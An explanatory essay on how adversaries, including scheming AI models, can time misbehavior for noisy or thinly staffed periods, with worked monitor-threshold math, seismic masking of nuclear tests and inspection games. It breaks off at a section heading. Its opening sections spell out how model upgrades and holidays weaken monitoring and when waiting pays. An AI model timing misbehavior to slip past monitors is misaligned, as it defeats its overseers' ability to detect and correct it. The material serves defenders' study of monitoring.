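# Timing misbehavior for periods when anomalies are expected

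## How noise and thin staffing change what a monitor catches

Organizations watch their computer networks, machines and AI systems for signs of harm, often by looking for unusual activity. A monitor (any person or program that watches activity and raises alerts) reports departures from a picture of normal behavior. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calls this strategy anomaly detection and describes it as treating everything unusual for a given computer or user as suspect. The strategy can catch misuse that nobody foresaw, but it works less well on days when unusual activity is expected.

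An adversary who knows when those days fall might wait for one. The adversary could be an outside attacker, a dishonest employee or a scheming model, meaning an AI model that behaves well while watched so it can pursue hidden goals later. The idea predates AI. Axelsson cites a 1948 text that advises tackling an electronic alarm while the building is in normal use, because staff who are used to false alarms will probably ignore a real one.

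When a bank installs a new version of its payments software, the new version might open connections and write files that the old one never did, all of them harmless. When a company upgrades the AI model behind its coding assistant, the new model might run different commands in a different order, so a monitor tuned to the old model gives its ordinary work high suspicion scores. An online shop's yearly sale might bring ten times the usual visitors, which gives the monitor ten times as much activity to check. On 25 December, the software may run much as it did the week before, but with one person watching the alerts instead of the usual eight.

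The release, the upgrade and the sale are noisy periods, when benign anomalies (unusual activity with a harmless cause) are much more frequent than usual. Christmas Day is a thinly staffed period, when fewer people than usual can investigate alerts or respond.

### From score to investigation

An anomaly monitor scores each piece of activity, such as a login, a file transfer, or a command that an AI agent runs. Activity gets a higher score the less it resembles what came before. The operator sets a threshold, and any score above it raises an alert. Someone then has to look up what the user or program was doing, perhaps phone a colleague, and decide whether harm is under way.

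A harmful act can go undetected at either stage. Its score may stay below the threshold, or it may raise an alert that sits in a queue until someone dismisses it. Detection probability is the chance that the monitor flags a given harmful act and someone recognizes it as harmful. Detection delay is the time between the act and that recognition. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless activity that raises an alert, and investigation capacity is the number of alerts the defender can examine in a given time.

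In a 2021 break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, most of the delay in stopping the attacker came after the software had raised an alert. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the attack from the center's logs. The attacker got into a server at 03:42 one morning in November, and the first alert went up two minutes later. More than a thousand others followed. An analyst recognized the attack and cut the server off at 07:11, nearly three and a half hours after the first alert. The center operates around the clock but has more people in during the day.

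### Three effects

Misbehavior timed for these periods can benefit from three separate effects, which people tend to conflate. There may be more benign anomalies, fewer investigators, and a slower response even after someone has recognized the harm, because the engineer who can take a server offline or the manager who has to approve it is away. Releases mainly add anomalies, while holidays mainly reduce the number of investigators and slow the response, without changing the monitor's scores.

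Weiß, Hosahalli Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*, measured how a software update affected a monitor's accuracy. Their test system ran a valet-parking service for four driverless vehicles, and the monitor tracked the processor and memory use of seven programs every second. Before the update, one program's processor load hovered around 45% of the scale. Afterwards it kept dropping to zero and spiking almost to the maximum. The monitor's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real anomalies caught with the share of alerts that were right, fell from 0.69 to 0.52. A separate check for changed conditions took about ten minutes to detect the shift, and retraining on the new behavior brought F1 back up to 0.65. These results come from one update on one test system, and the researchers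 supplied correct labels in place of a human expert's feedback, so a real operator would probably recover more slowly. *METANOIA* (2025), which describes an intrusion detector for long deployments, likewise begins with the problem that new applications and changed environments set off many alarms about behavior that is anomalous but not malicious.

The best numbers on holidays are about staffing. Semperis' *Ransomware Holiday Risk Report* (2025) found that 78% of organizations with a security operations center, the team that handles alerts, cut its staffing by half or more on weekends and holidays, and that 6% left it empty. The figures come from a survey of 1,500 IT and security professionals, according to IAPP's *Thought for the week*, a column from an association of privacy professionals. Semperis sells security products and the answers are self-reported, but respondents have little reason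 to exaggerate how thinly they staff their own offices.

Noise and thin staffing often occur at different times, so an attacker usually cannot take advantage of both at once. In the 1948 advice, the hours with the most false alarms were the hours when the building was full of people. *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats Using Game-Theory* (2017) points out that an attacker can choose either the night or the peak of the working day, while the defender has to fit security work around the business.

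### One upgrade in numbers

Suppose the scores of harmless activity follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the operator sets the threshold at 3. Then 0.13% of harmless activity raises an alert. If the scores of a harmful act follow the same distribution but with mean 4, the monitor flags it 84% of the time.

Now suppose an upgrade makes harmless activity slightly more unusual, raising its mean score from 0 to 1. The share above the threshold rises to 2.3%, so 100,000 pieces of activity a day produce 2,275 alerts instead of 135. The operator can't review that many and raises the threshold to 4, which brings the count back to 135. But the harmful act still scores 4 on average, which is now the threshold, so the adversary's chance of going unflagged rises from 16% to 50%.

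This loss assumes that the upgrade doesn't change the harmful act's score. If the upgrade also raises that score by 1, to 5, the monitor again flags the act 84% of the time and the defender loses nothing. Whether the score rises depends on what the monitor measures. If it scores each file transfer separately, a stolen file gets the same score as before, while the new software's transfers score closer to it than normal transfers used to. If it scores the total data leaving a server, the theft adds to whatever the new software sends, so the upgrade raises the theft's score too.

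A monitor can still miss a harmful act that adds to the activity from an upgrade, because an upgrade can make activity more erratic as well as higher, as it did in the valet-parking test. Suppose the mean of the total stays at 0 but its standard deviation doubles from 1 to 2. The operator then has to set the threshold at 6 to bring the false-alarm rate back to 0.13%, and a harmful act that adds 4 to the total crosses it only 16% of the time. This is called masking, in which a harmless signal hides a harmful one that occurs at the same time. Seismologists tested a case of it in 2025, with an explosion and an earthquake.

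| Situation | Threshold | Harmless activity that raises an alert | Chance that the monitor flags the harmful act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 3 | 0.13% | 84% |
| Harmless mean rises to 1, threshold unchanged | 3 | 2.3% | 84% |
| Harmless mean rises to 1, threshold raised | 4 | 0.13% | 50% |
| Harmless and harmful means both rise by 1 | 4 | 0.13% | 84% |
| Spread of all scores doubles, means unchanged | 6 | 0.13% | 16% |

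The 84% in the second row holds only if the team examines every alert. Suppose it can examine 200 alerts a day and always recognizes harm when it opens the right one. If it leaves the threshold at 3 and picks 200 of the 2,275 alerts at random, the detection probability is about 7%. If it takes the highest scores first, the probability is about 55%, because working from the top down has the same effect as raising the threshold.

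By the same calculation, the defender does much better on a holiday. If the team is halved, so that it can examine only 100 alerts, but the scores don't change, there are still only 135 alerts. A team that examines the highest-scoring alerts first catches the harmful act about 82% of the time. In this example, halving the team mostly slows the defender down, but if nobody is working, every alert waits until someone comes back.

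Instead of moving a threshold, real operators often take the cruder step of turning off a monitor's alerts in a particular circumstance. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied nine years of changes to a large public collection of detection rules. In one case, every upgrade of Microsoft's Defender antivirus software was raising an alert, so a maintainer added an exclusion to the rule. Each fix is sensible when it is made, but across the collection maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them only 304 times. The researchers estimate that 86.7% remain in force three years later. An exclusion added during a noisy period can therefore leave a gap for years, and an adversary who benefits from that gap later doesn't need to time its misbehavior.

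### Why alerts lose credibility

A flood of harmless alerts also changes what a single alert is worth. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alert is real:

P(harm | alert) = P(harm) × P(alert | harm) / [P(harm) × P(alert | harm) + P(no harm) × P(alert | no harm)]

Here P(alert | no harm) is the false alarm rate. Axelsson gives the example of a small site that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million are harmful. Even if the monitor flags all 20, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 adds about 10 false alerts, so about two-thirds of alerts are real. A rate of 1 in 1,000 adds about 1,000 false alerts, so about 2% are real. Improving the monitor's ability to spot intrusions barely changes these figures, because harmless records outnumber harmful ones by 50,000 to one.

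In the upgrade example, with one harmful act a day, the share of alerts that are real falls from about one in 160 before the upgrade to one in 2,700 after it. Raising the threshold to 4 restores the old number of alerts, but only one in 270 is real because the monitor flags fewer harmful acts. The share looks even lower in practice. Yang and colleagues counted between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day at the Illinois center, depending on the period, and tied only 0.01% of them to successful attacks. They found that 49% were correct matches on activity with a legitimate explanation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, still lists the rarity of real attacks as a primary driver of alert fatigue, more than two decades after Axelsson's paper.

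More false alarms don't necessarily make people miss more real ones. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) asked volunteers from a university's computing courses and IT staff lists to review 50 simulated login alarms and decide which to pass on to a senior analyst. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. (Layman and Roden call this share the "false alarm rate", which differs from the share of harmless activity that raises an alert.) The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer, and its median precision, the share of passed-on alarms that were real, was 0.33 against 0.80 for the other group. The share of real alarms caught did not differ significantly between the groups. The medians were 86% with more false alarms and 83% with fewer, but the means were 69% and 78%, and with 51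 people in the analysis, a real drop of that size could easily have gone undetected. An earlier experiment that Layman and Roden discuss did find a drop when 99% of the alarms were false.

The noisier group needed 21.4 seconds per alarm instead of 15.6, so an analyst would get through about 27% fewer alerts an hour just when there are more of them. A one-hour session cannot show what happens over months, but *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) collects longer-run evidence. Security analysts learn to ignore whole classes of alert that harmless local behavior explains, and in hospitals, where at least 85% of alarms are invalid, frequent false alarms measurably slow the response to real events. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) describes engineers who begin to ignore or disable noisy signals from monitors of machine-learning systems. After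 an update, analysts could similarly dismiss a whole class of alerts as "just the new version."

### Telling choice from coincidence

A defender can miss misbehavior that falls in a noisy or thinly staffed hour by chance. Showing that adversaries choose such hours requires a base rate, a plausible way for them to know when those hours occur, and some reason to rule out other causes.

The base rate is how often something would happen without the cause under study. Yang and colleagues had start times to the hour for 88 attacks on the Illinois center, and more of them began in off-hours than in working hours. But their off-hours run from midnight to 8 a.m. and from 6 p.m. to midnight, which is 14 hours of the 24, so attacks spread evenly around the clock would put 58% of the total there. Similarly, a figure like 88% of ransomware outside working hours should be compared with 76%, the share of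 all hours that fall outside a 40-hour week. Semperis reports that 52% of ransomware attacks in its survey fell on a weekend or holiday. Those days make up roughly 31% of the year, so the 52% is above the base rate.

Weekends and public holidays are easy to anticipate. So is a software release if the vendor announces the date. An internal model upgrade may be known only to employees and any AI system that can read their plans. A claim that someone waited for an upgrade is weak if they had no way to know it was coming.

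Other causes are the hardest to rule out. Yang and colleagues say they have no evidence that attackers aim for off-hours, and suggest that attackers in other time zones may be working normal hours where they live. Their data also show that the center's discoveries of attacks peak between 8 and 10 a.m. and are rarest on Sundays, which reflects when analysts are at work. Anyone who mistook discovery times for attack times would conclude that attackers avoid the weekend.

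The claim that attackers exploit the distraction of mergers needs more support. Semperis reports that 60% of attacks followed a merger, a round of layoffs or a similar corporate event, and one of its experts attributes this to distraction, which ransomware groups thrive on. That may be right, but the report doesn't say how many of the surveyed companies had such an event without an attack. A merger also joins two networks and combines their weaknesses, so attacks might well rise even if attackers didn't time them to the merger.

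### What waiting costs

An adversary may act on an ordinary day instead of waiting for a noisy one, partly because the opportunity may be gone by then. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model someone who has a secret way into a rival's computers and must decide when to use it. They define persistence as the probability that an unused opportunity still works in the next period. In their example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6, and using the opportunity halves its chance of surviving. The best policy is to act at once, however low the stakes, if persistence is 10%, but to wait for stakes of 4 or more if it is 100%.

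The same reasoning limits how long an adversary can usefully wait for the upgrade. An adversary who acts today has a 16% chance of going unflagged, compared with 50% after the operator raises the threshold. If only getting through once matters, waiting is better when the opportunity has more than a 32% chance of surviving until then. With a 90% chance of surviving each week, that allows a wait of up to ten weeks. A heavy penalty for being caught would justify a longer wait, but a patch, a password change or a reassignment could remove the opportunity any day.

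A predictable choice also lets an attacker prepare. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) models a defender who accounts for this. The defender's losses include every false alarm and all damage before detection. For each possible threshold, the defender works out the attacker's best moment to strike, then picks the threshold that minimizes losses given that timing. In related models, called inspection games, an inspector with few inspections faces someone who chooses when to break a rule. The results depend heavily on commitment, the inspector's ability to announce a randomized inspection plan and be believed.

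In the upgrade example, the defender usually knows the date, often better than the adversary does, and can prepare simply by adding staff. Leaving the threshold at 3 and examining all 2,275 alerts keeps the detection probability at 84%. At 21 seconds per alert, the rate in Layman and Roden's noisier group, that is about 13 hours of work, or two extra people for a day. Real investigations take longer than a first glance at a login record, so the work would take more time than this, and it would recur every day until somebody retrains the monitor.

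## Hiding a nuclear test in an earthquake

The clearest measurement of masking comes from seismology. Researchers wanted to know whether a country could hide a banned underground nuclear test by conducting it during an earthquake in the same region. They added recordings of real explosions to recordings of real earthquakes and counted how often a detector still found the explosion.

### How a seismic network finds an explosion

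The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which countries began signing in 1996, prohibits all nuclear explosions. An organization in Vienna watches for violations with a worldwide network of sensors. The US National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) describes a planned network of 170 seismic stations. Many of the 50 main stations are arrays, groups of seismometers that together show which direction a wave came from.

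A station must first pick a signal out of the background shaking of the ground. Software then groups the signals that different stations recorded from the same event and uses their arrival times to work out where and when it happened. Analysts in the member countries then judge whether the event was an earthquake or an explosion.

An explosion pushes rock outward, which makes strong P-waves. These arrive first, and they push and pull the ground along their direction of travel. In an earthquake, rock slides along a fault and makes stronger S-waves, which shake the ground sideways and travel at about 60% of the speed of P-waves. Strong P-waves with weak S-waves therefore suggest an explosion. Depth also helps tell the two apart, since nobody can bury a bomb 10 km down. These methods still make mistakes, and some misclassified a North Korean test in 2017. According to ANU Reporter's *new method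 to more accurately spot underground nuclear tests*, revised statistics raised the share of 140 known US explosions that were correctly identified from 82% to 99%.

The Council estimated that monitors could reliably detect explosions equivalent to about 200 tons of TNT from far away, about 20 tons with stations within 1,600 km, and about 5 tons with sensors at the test site. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15,000 tons. Monitors have to find these explosions among more than 600 recorded earthquakes a day. Seismic events that could be either earthquakes or explosions partly prompted Melvin Dresher's 1962 inspection game.

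### Why fire during an earthquake?

After an earthquake's first waves arrive, scattered waves keep the ground shaking. Seismologists call this later shaking the coda. *Seismological evasion*, an older technical report for the US Department of Energy, examines a violator who waits for a large earthquake and then sets off a nuclear explosion so that its P-waves arrive during the coda. The report counts evasion as successful if the chance that three or more stations detect the explosion is below 10%, and monitoring as successful if that chance is 90%.

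The earthquake's waves and the explosion's waves start from different places, so the time between their arrivals varies from station to station. Suppose an earthquake strikes 250 km north of the test site, and the violator fires when the earthquake's P-waves reach the site about 40 seconds later. At stations to the south, the P-waves from both events arrive together. But a station north of the earthquake records the explosion about 80 seconds after the earthquake, when the shaking has partly died down. *Seismological evasion* therefore concludes that the explosion must be considerably smaller than the earthquake to stay hidden.

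### A detector that matches shapes

Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro-Diaz (2025), in *Signals of Explosions in Earthquakes*, tested the idea with a correlation detector, one of the most sensitive tools available. It compares incoming ground motion with a template, a recording of an earlier explosion at the same site. Waves from the same place follow the same path through the rock, so a second explosion there leaves a recording of nearly the same shape, even if the explosion is much smaller.

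The detector slides the template along the incoming record and calculates a score at each moment:

r = ⟨x, u⟩ / (‖x‖ ‖u‖)

In this formula, x is a stretch of the incoming record and u is the template. The numerator multiplies the two recordings point by point and sums the results, so it is large when their peaks and troughs line up. The denominator divides by the overall size of each recording, so r depends on their shape rather than their amplitude. A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated shaking scores close to 0. Combining the scores from all the sensors in an array makes a weak match stand out more.

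*The detection of low magnitude seismic events using array-based waveform correlation* (Gibbons and Ringdal, 2017) applied this method to a weak event that followed another in the Kara Sea, north of Russia, in August 1997. A conventional detector, which looks for a sudden rise in energy, barely registered the weak event at one array and missed it at a more distant one. Correlation detected it clearly at both. *One Magnitude Unit Reduction in Detection Threshold by Cross Correlation* (Schaff and Waldhauser, 2010) reported that the method lowered the smallest detectable magnitude in California by about one unit, which means it could detect waves with a tenth of the amplitude.

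An earthquake weakens the match without removing any of the explosion's signal. If the other shaking doesn't resemble the template, r is roughly the square root of the explosion's share of the total energy in that stretch of record. So r is about 0.5 when the explosion supplies a quarter of the energy, but falls to about 0.1 when an earthquake cuts that share to 1%. Chance matches may produce values that high. The usual detector also isn't designed to account for earthquakes. *A waveform detector that targets template–decorrelated signals and achieves its predicted performance* explains that a correlation detector tests for "template plus noise" against "only noise", while real records also contain signals from other events.

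### Injecting explosions into real records

Measuring the loss directly would require many explosions that happened to coincide with earthquakes, and very few recordings of that kind exist. Simulated explosions were no substitute, because small blasts produce high-frequency waves that nobody can yet model accurately at a distance. So Carmichael and colleagues made their own combinations. Carmichael and Nemzek (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Predictive Capability of Detectors that Process Waveforms from Explosions*, set out an earlier version of the procedure in detail. It works like this:

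1. Take a recording of a real explosion. The 2025 experiment used explosions in Nevada, recorded by an array there called NVAR.
2. Shrink it to imitate a smaller explosion. To imitate one of magnitude m from a recording of magnitude m₀, multiply the recording by 10^(m − m₀), so one magnitude unit less means a tenth of the height.
3. Add the shrunken signal to a real continuous record and note the time. The 2025 experiment added some signals to stretches with no known earthquakes and others on top of earthquakes.
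4. Run the detector and count a success when its score crosses the threshold at a noted time. Crossings at other times are false alarms.
5. Divide the successes by the number of signals added, and repeat for other sizes of explosion.

The comparison is meaningful only if the threshold keeps the false alarm rate constant. In their radio test, Carmichael and Nemzek set the threshold so that noise alone had a one in 100 million chance of triggering the detector. They injected signals from an 11.6 kg explosive charge into noise from 12 different days and compared the results with theory. Detection rates measured on one day predicted those on other days better than the theoretical curves did, which is a good reason to measure a monitor's losses instead of calculating them.

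In the 2025 experiment, the detector found a shallowly buried 1.7-ton explosion 97% of the time in ordinary background noise, but 37% of the time in earthquake interference. The lower figure applies when an earthquake happens within 100 seconds and about 250 km of the explosion, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025). The records came from two separate months in 2019.

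The researchers also tried to detect earthquakes within swarms, bursts of many similar earthquakes in one area. When the signals overlapped, detection fell from 92% to 16%. This suggests that catalogs miss many of the small earthquakes in swarms and aftershock sequences.

These figures come from one array and one kind of detector. The test was also easier than real monitoring because the injected signal was a scaled-down copy of an explosion recording. A new explosion nearby or at a different depth would match less well, and a small explosion has proportionally more high-frequency energy than a scaled-down recording of a larger one. Real detection rates would probably be lower both with and without an earthquake, but the large drop between the two conditions is more reliable than either rate.

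### The 2012 report

The National Research Council listed hiding a test in an earthquake among proposals it considered unlikely to succeed. It argued that filtering by frequency would separate the signal of a small explosion from that of a large earthquake. Arrays of seismometers would separate waves that arrived from different directions or at different speeds, and the stations closest to the explosion would record it best. A violator would also typically have to wait years for a large earthquake nearby.

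The two studies concern earthquakes of different sizes. A large earthquake releases relatively more of its energy at low frequencies, so a filter can remove much of its signal and leave that of the small explosion. A small earthquake is rich in the same high frequencies as the explosion, and most background earthquakes are small. The 2025 result also counts against the Council's confidence in arrays, because the detector combined signals from an array's sensors and still missed most of the explosions. The result doesn't show what stations elsewhere would have recorded.

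They also dealt with explosions of different sizes. The Council was mainly concerned with tests large enough to be useful for weapons, and treated testing below the detection level as a separate problem. An explosion of 1.7 tons is below even its 5-ton figure for sensors at the test site. *Can earthquakes hide underground explosions?* (2025), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where Carmichael works, says that masking requires an explosion small enough for only one array to detect. So the experiment disproves the general claim that earthquakes cannot hide explosions, but it does not show that a country could hide a 200-ton test this way.

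A violator might try to raise the limit by setting off a larger device in a big underground cavity, which muffles the seismic waves. In the best case on record, a 380-ton US test in a salt cavity in 1966, the waves were about 70 times smaller than normal. With that reduction, a test of about 120 tons would look like one of 1.7 tons. But the violator would also have to build the cavity, which would be a large and visible construction project.

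### How long would the violator wait?

The Council gives a worldwide average of about 21 seismic events a day above magnitude 4, and about ten times as many for each unit the magnitude threshold is lowered. A circle with a radius of 250 km covers roughly 196,000 square kilometers, about 1/2,600 of the Earth's surface. If earthquakes were spread evenly, and the factor of ten also held for larger ones, the average waits for an earthquake inside the circle would be as follows.

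| Earthquakes above magnitude | Worldwide, per day | Average wait for one within 250 km |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,100 | 1.2 days |
| 3 | 210 | 12 days |
| 4 | 21 | 4 months |
| 5 | 2.1 | 3.4 years |
| 6 | 0.21 | 34 years |

The Council's formula for Nevada gives a 1.7-ton nuclear explosion a magnitude of about 1.3. A magnitude 3 earthquake at the same distance produces waves about 50 times as large. If that margin is enough to hide the explosion, the violator has to wait about 12 days for such an earthquake. With the same margin, hiding a 200-ton test takes an earthquake of about magnitude 5.1 and a wait of four years, and hiding a one-kiloton test takes about magnitude 5.8 and a wait of 20 years. The Council's "wait of years" is therefore about right for the tests it was worried about, but much too long for very small ones.

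Earthquakes are not spread evenly. In a region ten times as active as the average, each wait would be a tenth as long, and in a quiet region it could be far longer. Because the region around North Korea's test site now has more instruments, seismologists have also found more small earthquakes near the site than they once thought occurred there.

Throughout the wait, the device has to sit underground, ready to fire, and its crew has to keep it secret. When an earthquake comes, the violator must notice it, judge its size and fire within what is left of the 100 seconds. From 250 km away, the P-waves take about 40 of those seconds to arrive. An aftershock sequence or a swarm would make this easier, because small earthquakes follow one another for days and the violator could fire in the middle of them. The violator would still be gambling on where the next one struck and how large it was.

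A mine's operator can schedule a blast to coincide with a nuclear test, which isn't possible with an earthquake, but the blast would probably hide only a small test. Miners usually fire a large charge as a series of small ones, which makes weak waves for the amount of explosive. The Council cites an estimate that a hidden explosion must be no more than 10% of the size of the blast, or about 20 to 60 tons at the largest mines. Regular blasting also gives analysts a long record, which makes it easier to learn what a normal blast there looks like.

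Even with perfect timing, a test has a 37% chance of being detected by just one array, far above the 10% limit in *Seismological evasion*. Developing a weapon usually takes several tests. If each had an independent 37% chance of detection, a violator would hide three in a row only 25% of the time.

### Sensors that an earthquake doesn't affect

An underground nuclear explosion also creates radioactive gases, which can escape through cracks in the rock. The planned monitoring network includes 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive particles, 40 of which also measure xenon gas. An earthquake may mask the explosion's seismic waves, but it produces no fission xenon. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) points out that a violator has to keep every kind of signal low enough to escape notice. The Los Alamos laboratory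 likewise says that hiding an explosion requires preventing any leak of radioactive material, and Soviet tests in hard rock often leaked.

Suppose air sampling has a 50% chance of revealing a test, with or without an earthquake. Together with the seismic detector, it would catch 98.5% of tests in quiet conditions and 68.5% during an earthquake, when the detector alone would catch 37%. Replacing air sampling with a second seismic array that had the same 97% detection rate and wasn't affected by the earthquake would raise the combined rate during the earthquake to 98%. But a second array that recorded the same overlapping signals might miss the same explosions and add almost nothing, so it is important that the new sensor fail for a different reason from the old one.

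Analysts can also track when a network's sensors are least reliable. Kvaerna (1994) describes a way to estimate, moment by moment, the largest event in a chosen area that the network could have missed. That size rises during an earthquake. Kvaerna and Ringdal (1998) propose using the method on a global network to find the intervals when undetected events are especially likely, including those when a key station is out of order. Analysts can then re-examine those few minutes with other methods.

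### Injection tests for other monitors

Other defenders can measure how much a noisy period weakens detection in the same way. A bank could save the log entries from a staged theft, insert copies into the logs of an ordinary week and of a week when it installed new software, and run the same monitor on both. As in the seismic tests, the bank would have to set a separate threshold for each week to keep the false alarm rate the same. The difference in detection rates would show how much a thief gains by waiting for the software installation, at least at the stage where the monitor raises an alert.

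Seismic waves add together almost exactly, so a recording with an injected explosion is close to what the array would have picked up. Computer logs don't combine as simply, because the new software might block the theft or change the traces it leaves. Pasting old entries into new logs would hide both effects. Staging the theft again on a test copy of the new system would give a more realistic signal to inject.

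## The inspection game: choosing when to violate and when to look

A nuclear test ban may let an inspector visit the sites of only a few suspicious tremors each year. The inspector must choose which tremors to investigate, and a government that wants to pass off a test as an earthquake must choose when to test. Dresher (1962) analyzed this problem as a game in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, written for RAND, an American research institute. The analysis also covers an inspector who checks items from an assembly line under a limit on arms production. Later researchers applied similar games to customs patrols, tax audits and nuclear safeguards.

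In Dresher's game, an inspection works equally well in every period, so no period is noisy. Timing still matters because the violator can wait until the inspector has no inspections left.

### How the game works

The game has n periods, and the inspector can inspect in at most m of them, where m is less than n. In each period, the inspector decides whether to inspect and the violator simultaneously decides whether to act. The violator can act at most once. If the inspector inspects in the period when the violator acts, the inspector catches the violator and the game ends. The violator sees every inspection and so always knows how many are left.

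A successful violation gains the violator 1 and costs the inspector 1. If the inspector catches the violator, the violator pays a penalty b and the inspector gains b. If nobody violates, both get 0. Let v(n, m) be the inspector's expected payoff when both sides play as well as they can. The inspector's payoffs in the first period are then:

| | Violator waits | Violator acts |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector looks | v(n − 1, m − 1) | b |
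| Inspector doesn't look | v(n − 1, m) | −1 |

Once no inspections are left, the violator can act without being caught, so v(n, 0) = −1. If there are as many inspections as periods, the inspector looks every period and the violator never acts, so v(n, n) = 0.

In between, neither side can afford to be predictable. If the inspector were certain to look, the violator would wait. But if the violator were certain to wait, the inspector would save the inspection for later, and then the violator would do better to act. Both therefore have to randomize. von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives the solution:

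v(n, m) = −C(n − 1, m) / s(n, m)

p = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m)

s(n, m) = C(n, 0)bᵐ + C(n, 1)bᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(n, m)

Here p is the probability that the inspector looks in the first period, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. After each period, the players apply the same formulas to the periods and inspections that remain.

### Four periods and one inspection

When n = 4, m = 1 and b = 1, we have s(4, 1) = 1 + 4 = 5 and C(3, 1) = 3, so the game is worth −3/5 to the inspector, who looks in the first period with probability 1/5.

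Working backward from the end gives the same answer. Suppose two periods are left and the inspector inspects now with probability p. If the violator acts now, the inspector gets +1 by inspecting and −1 otherwise, for an average of 2p − 1. If the violator waits, the inspector gets −1 if the inspection has been used and 0 if it hasn't, for an average of −p. The inspector chooses p to make these averages equal, so that the violator can't gain by choosing one period over the other. That makes p = 1/3 and the value −1/3. The calculation for three periods left uses this value, and so on.

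| Periods left | Value after a look, if the violator waits | Value after no look, if the violator waits | Probability of looking now | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| 3 | −1 | −1/3 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| 4 | −1 | −1/2 | 1/5 | −3/5 |

Before the first period, the inspection has a 1/5 chance of falling in each of the first three periods and a 2/5 chance of falling in the last. A violator who violates immediately succeeds 80% of the time and pays the penalty 20% of the time, for an average gain of 0.6. A violator who waits for the inspection to pass before violating succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise complies, which also averages 0.6.

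More inspections reduce the violator's expected gain, from 0.6 with one inspection in four periods to 0.27 with two and 0.07 with three. A heavier penalty also reduces the gain, and it shifts the inspection later. If the penalty is ten times the reward, the expected gain with one inspection is 0.21. The inspector then looks in each of the first three periods with probability only 1/14 and in the last with probability 11/14, because a small risk of a large penalty is enough to hold the violator back early on.

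Real inspectors seldom know whether they have already missed a violation, but von Stengel shows that they don't need to know. The inspection probabilities stay the same when the violator plans several violations with different rewards, as long as the penalty is proportional to the reward at stake and the game ends the first time the violator is caught.

The inspector's best strategy changes if violations can continue after a catch. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, describes someone with 20 truckloads of toxic waste who has 20 days to dump them in a river, one a day, while an inspector can watch on only one day. Legal disposal of a load costs half as much as the fine for dumping it. The inspector should use the single inspection on the first day with probability 1/2, compared with 1/21 in von Stengel's version with b = 1. A catch no longer prevents later dumping, so each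 day's risk of a fine has to outweigh the cost of disposing of that day's load legally.

### Announcing the plan

In Dresher's game the inspector gains from catching a violation. But any violation means the treaty failed to prevent it, so the inspector would usually prefer that none had occurred. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, allowed for this preference and let the inspector announce a randomized plan in advance. The other side can't reply with a threat, because it has promised to comply and can't openly say it will violate the treaty.

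The announcement changes what the violator does, even though the inspector's plan stays the same. Suppose, in the game with four periods and one inspection, that a catch costs the inspector half as much as an undetected violation. von Stengel's formulas then give these results:

| | Without an announced plan | With an announced plan that the violator believes |
|---|---|---|
| Violation succeeds | 77% | 60% |
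| Inspector catches the violator | 17% | 0% |
| No violation | 6% | 40% |
| Inspector's expected loss | 0.86 | 0.60 |

With the announced plan, the violator behaves for as long as an inspection remains. At the announced probabilities, acting and waiting are equally good for the violator, but the inspector can make waiting strictly better by raising the probability of looking very slightly, with almost no loss to the inspector. This doesn't work without an announcement, because an inspector who expected good behavior would save the inspection, and the violator would foresee this and act.

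Under the announced plan, violations succeed only after the inspector has used the inspection, when commitment no longer helps.

The plan is also hard to keep up, because when it works, inspections find nothing and the inspector is tempted to skip them. Von Stengel describes using a roulette wheel with verifiable odds to decide in each period whether to inspect. A company could similarly use a random draw to choose which alerts its analysts investigate, and have an auditor check that they followed the draw. Employees might hear about this and believe it. An outside attacker who has never heard of the plan won't be deterred by it, but the random checks may still catch the attack.

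### Hidden inspections and missed violations

A violator will almost certainly notice a treaty inspector arriving with a team and equipment, but is much less likely to notice an analyst reading computer logs. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) compares the two situations. If the violator can't see whether the inspection has taken place, the inspector should choose one of the four periods at random. The violator then succeeds 75% of the time and is penalized 25% of the time, so the expected gain is 0.5 instead of 0.6. Real monitors can often inspect unseen, but they lose this advantage if the adversary can see how many alerts are waiting or when the analysts go home.

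Dresher also assumes that an inspection never misses a violation in progress. A small miss rate helps the violator only slightly. With visible inspections, a miss rate of 10% raises the violator's expected gain from 0.6 to 0.625. But Avenhaus and Krieger find that the violator always commits a violation at some point if inspections miss more than b/(b + d) of violations, where d is the reward, because violating then has a positive expected gain even when an inspection is certain. This threshold is one half when the reward equals the penalty. With a miss rate of 60%, the expected gain is 0.8.

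This gives a simple test for deterrence. A detection probability P deters someone who weighs rewards against penalties if

P × penalty > (1 − P) × reward

A noisy period can push P below the level that satisfies this test, even if the defender keeps looking as often as before.

### Ten quiet days and a release day

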